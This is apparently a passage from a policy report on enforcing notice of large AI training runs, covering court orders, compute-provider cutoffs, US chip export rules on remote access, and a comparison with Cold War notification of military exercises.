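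While a run is in progress, a court could order the developer to stop. Egan and Heim would also let the government direct a compute provider to cut off a customer that broke the rules, which could end a run on rented computers the same day. A developer with its own data centre would have to switch off the run itself, under threat of further penalties.

Executives may respond more strongly to the threat of personal penalties. PolicyRisk reports that wilfully breaking an emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act could lead to a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, and a vague definition of when a run starts would help the defence. A notice law could make intent easier to prove by requiring a named executive to certify each year that the company had reported every run above the threshold, much as American chief executives certify their companies'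 accounts. An executive who knew of a hidden run would then have to sign a false statement.

### Runs in other countries

A legislature can regulate some foreign training runs by setting rules for access to its market. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. This gives a developer that wants European customers a reason to notify the Commission, but it gives none to a government training a model for its own army.

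The United States can also set conditions on the chips it exports. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows certain chip sales to China only if the buyer checks its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use. A similar condition could require buyers to report large training runs. That condition would be hard to enforce after delivery, because the United States cannot take the chips back. Egan and Heim point out that a company renting out the same chips can cut off a customer at any time.

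Companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips in the mid-2020s, but many rented them in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule was to take effect on publication, which the bureau had scheduled for 19 November.

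The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The example cluster is roughly 67 times that size. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers even clusters far too small for a frontier run.

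Several parts of the rule would be useful in a notice law. It counts data centres that share work together, so splitting a cluster between sites is a less effective way to avoid the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers intermediaries that train models for companies in the restricted countries. If a data centre refuses to supply information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the chip supplier knew of the forbidden use. This gives the supplier a strong reason to insist on answers, even in a country where American officials cannot carry out inspections.

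But the rule does not require anyone to report a training run. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if suppliers report the shipments monthly. Those reports could show that an American developer was building a large cluster in Malaysia, but not what it planned to train there. The Malaysian government may learn more, since its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

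The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The bureau now says the ban has applied since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Congress could prevent the same dispute over a notice law by stating in the law that it covers rented computing and foreign data centres.

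Strict rules in one country may also drive customers to providers elsewhere. Egan and Heim therefore want the United States to seek agreement with other countries that host many data centres. China is unlikely to accept American export rules as a way of monitoring its developers, so notice of Chinese runs would probably need an agreement between the two governments.

### Notice of military exercises

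Rival states have previously agreed to give each other advance notice. During the Cold War, each side in Europe feared that the other would use a military exercise to hide preparations for an attack. Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to announce large exercises in advance, and they agreed on stricter terms at Stockholm in 1986. Both were political commitments without legal force.

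| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises covered | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | If the host chose to invite them | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | On demand, with no right to refuse |

States announced most large exercises under the Helsinki terms, but other states could do little if a notice was incomplete. In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging Poland's communist government, the Soviet Union held an exercise called Zapad-81 with about 100,000 troops. Its notice left out the exercise's name and the number of troops, both of which the Helsinki terms required. The United States called this a violation but had no right to send inspectors.

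Under the Stockholm terms, a state that doubted a notice could demand an inspection, and the host had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and inspections on both sides followed. Compliance was clearly better than before. Inspection may not be the only reason, because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was already seeking better relations with the West.

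Later agreements lowered the thresholds, and states found ways to stay below them. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise, just under the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers from every participating state. Several Western governments thought the true number was much higher.

Two governments could agree to announce training runs above a compute threshold and accept a few inspections a year, but this would be harder to check than an agreement to announce troop movements. Satellites can detect an army assembling, and 13,000 soldiers cannot disappear in 36 hours. A developer could stop a training run and switch the chips to other work within minutes of hearing that inspectors were coming. Inspectors would therefore need records that the developer could not rewrite, such as meter readings kept by the electricity company.
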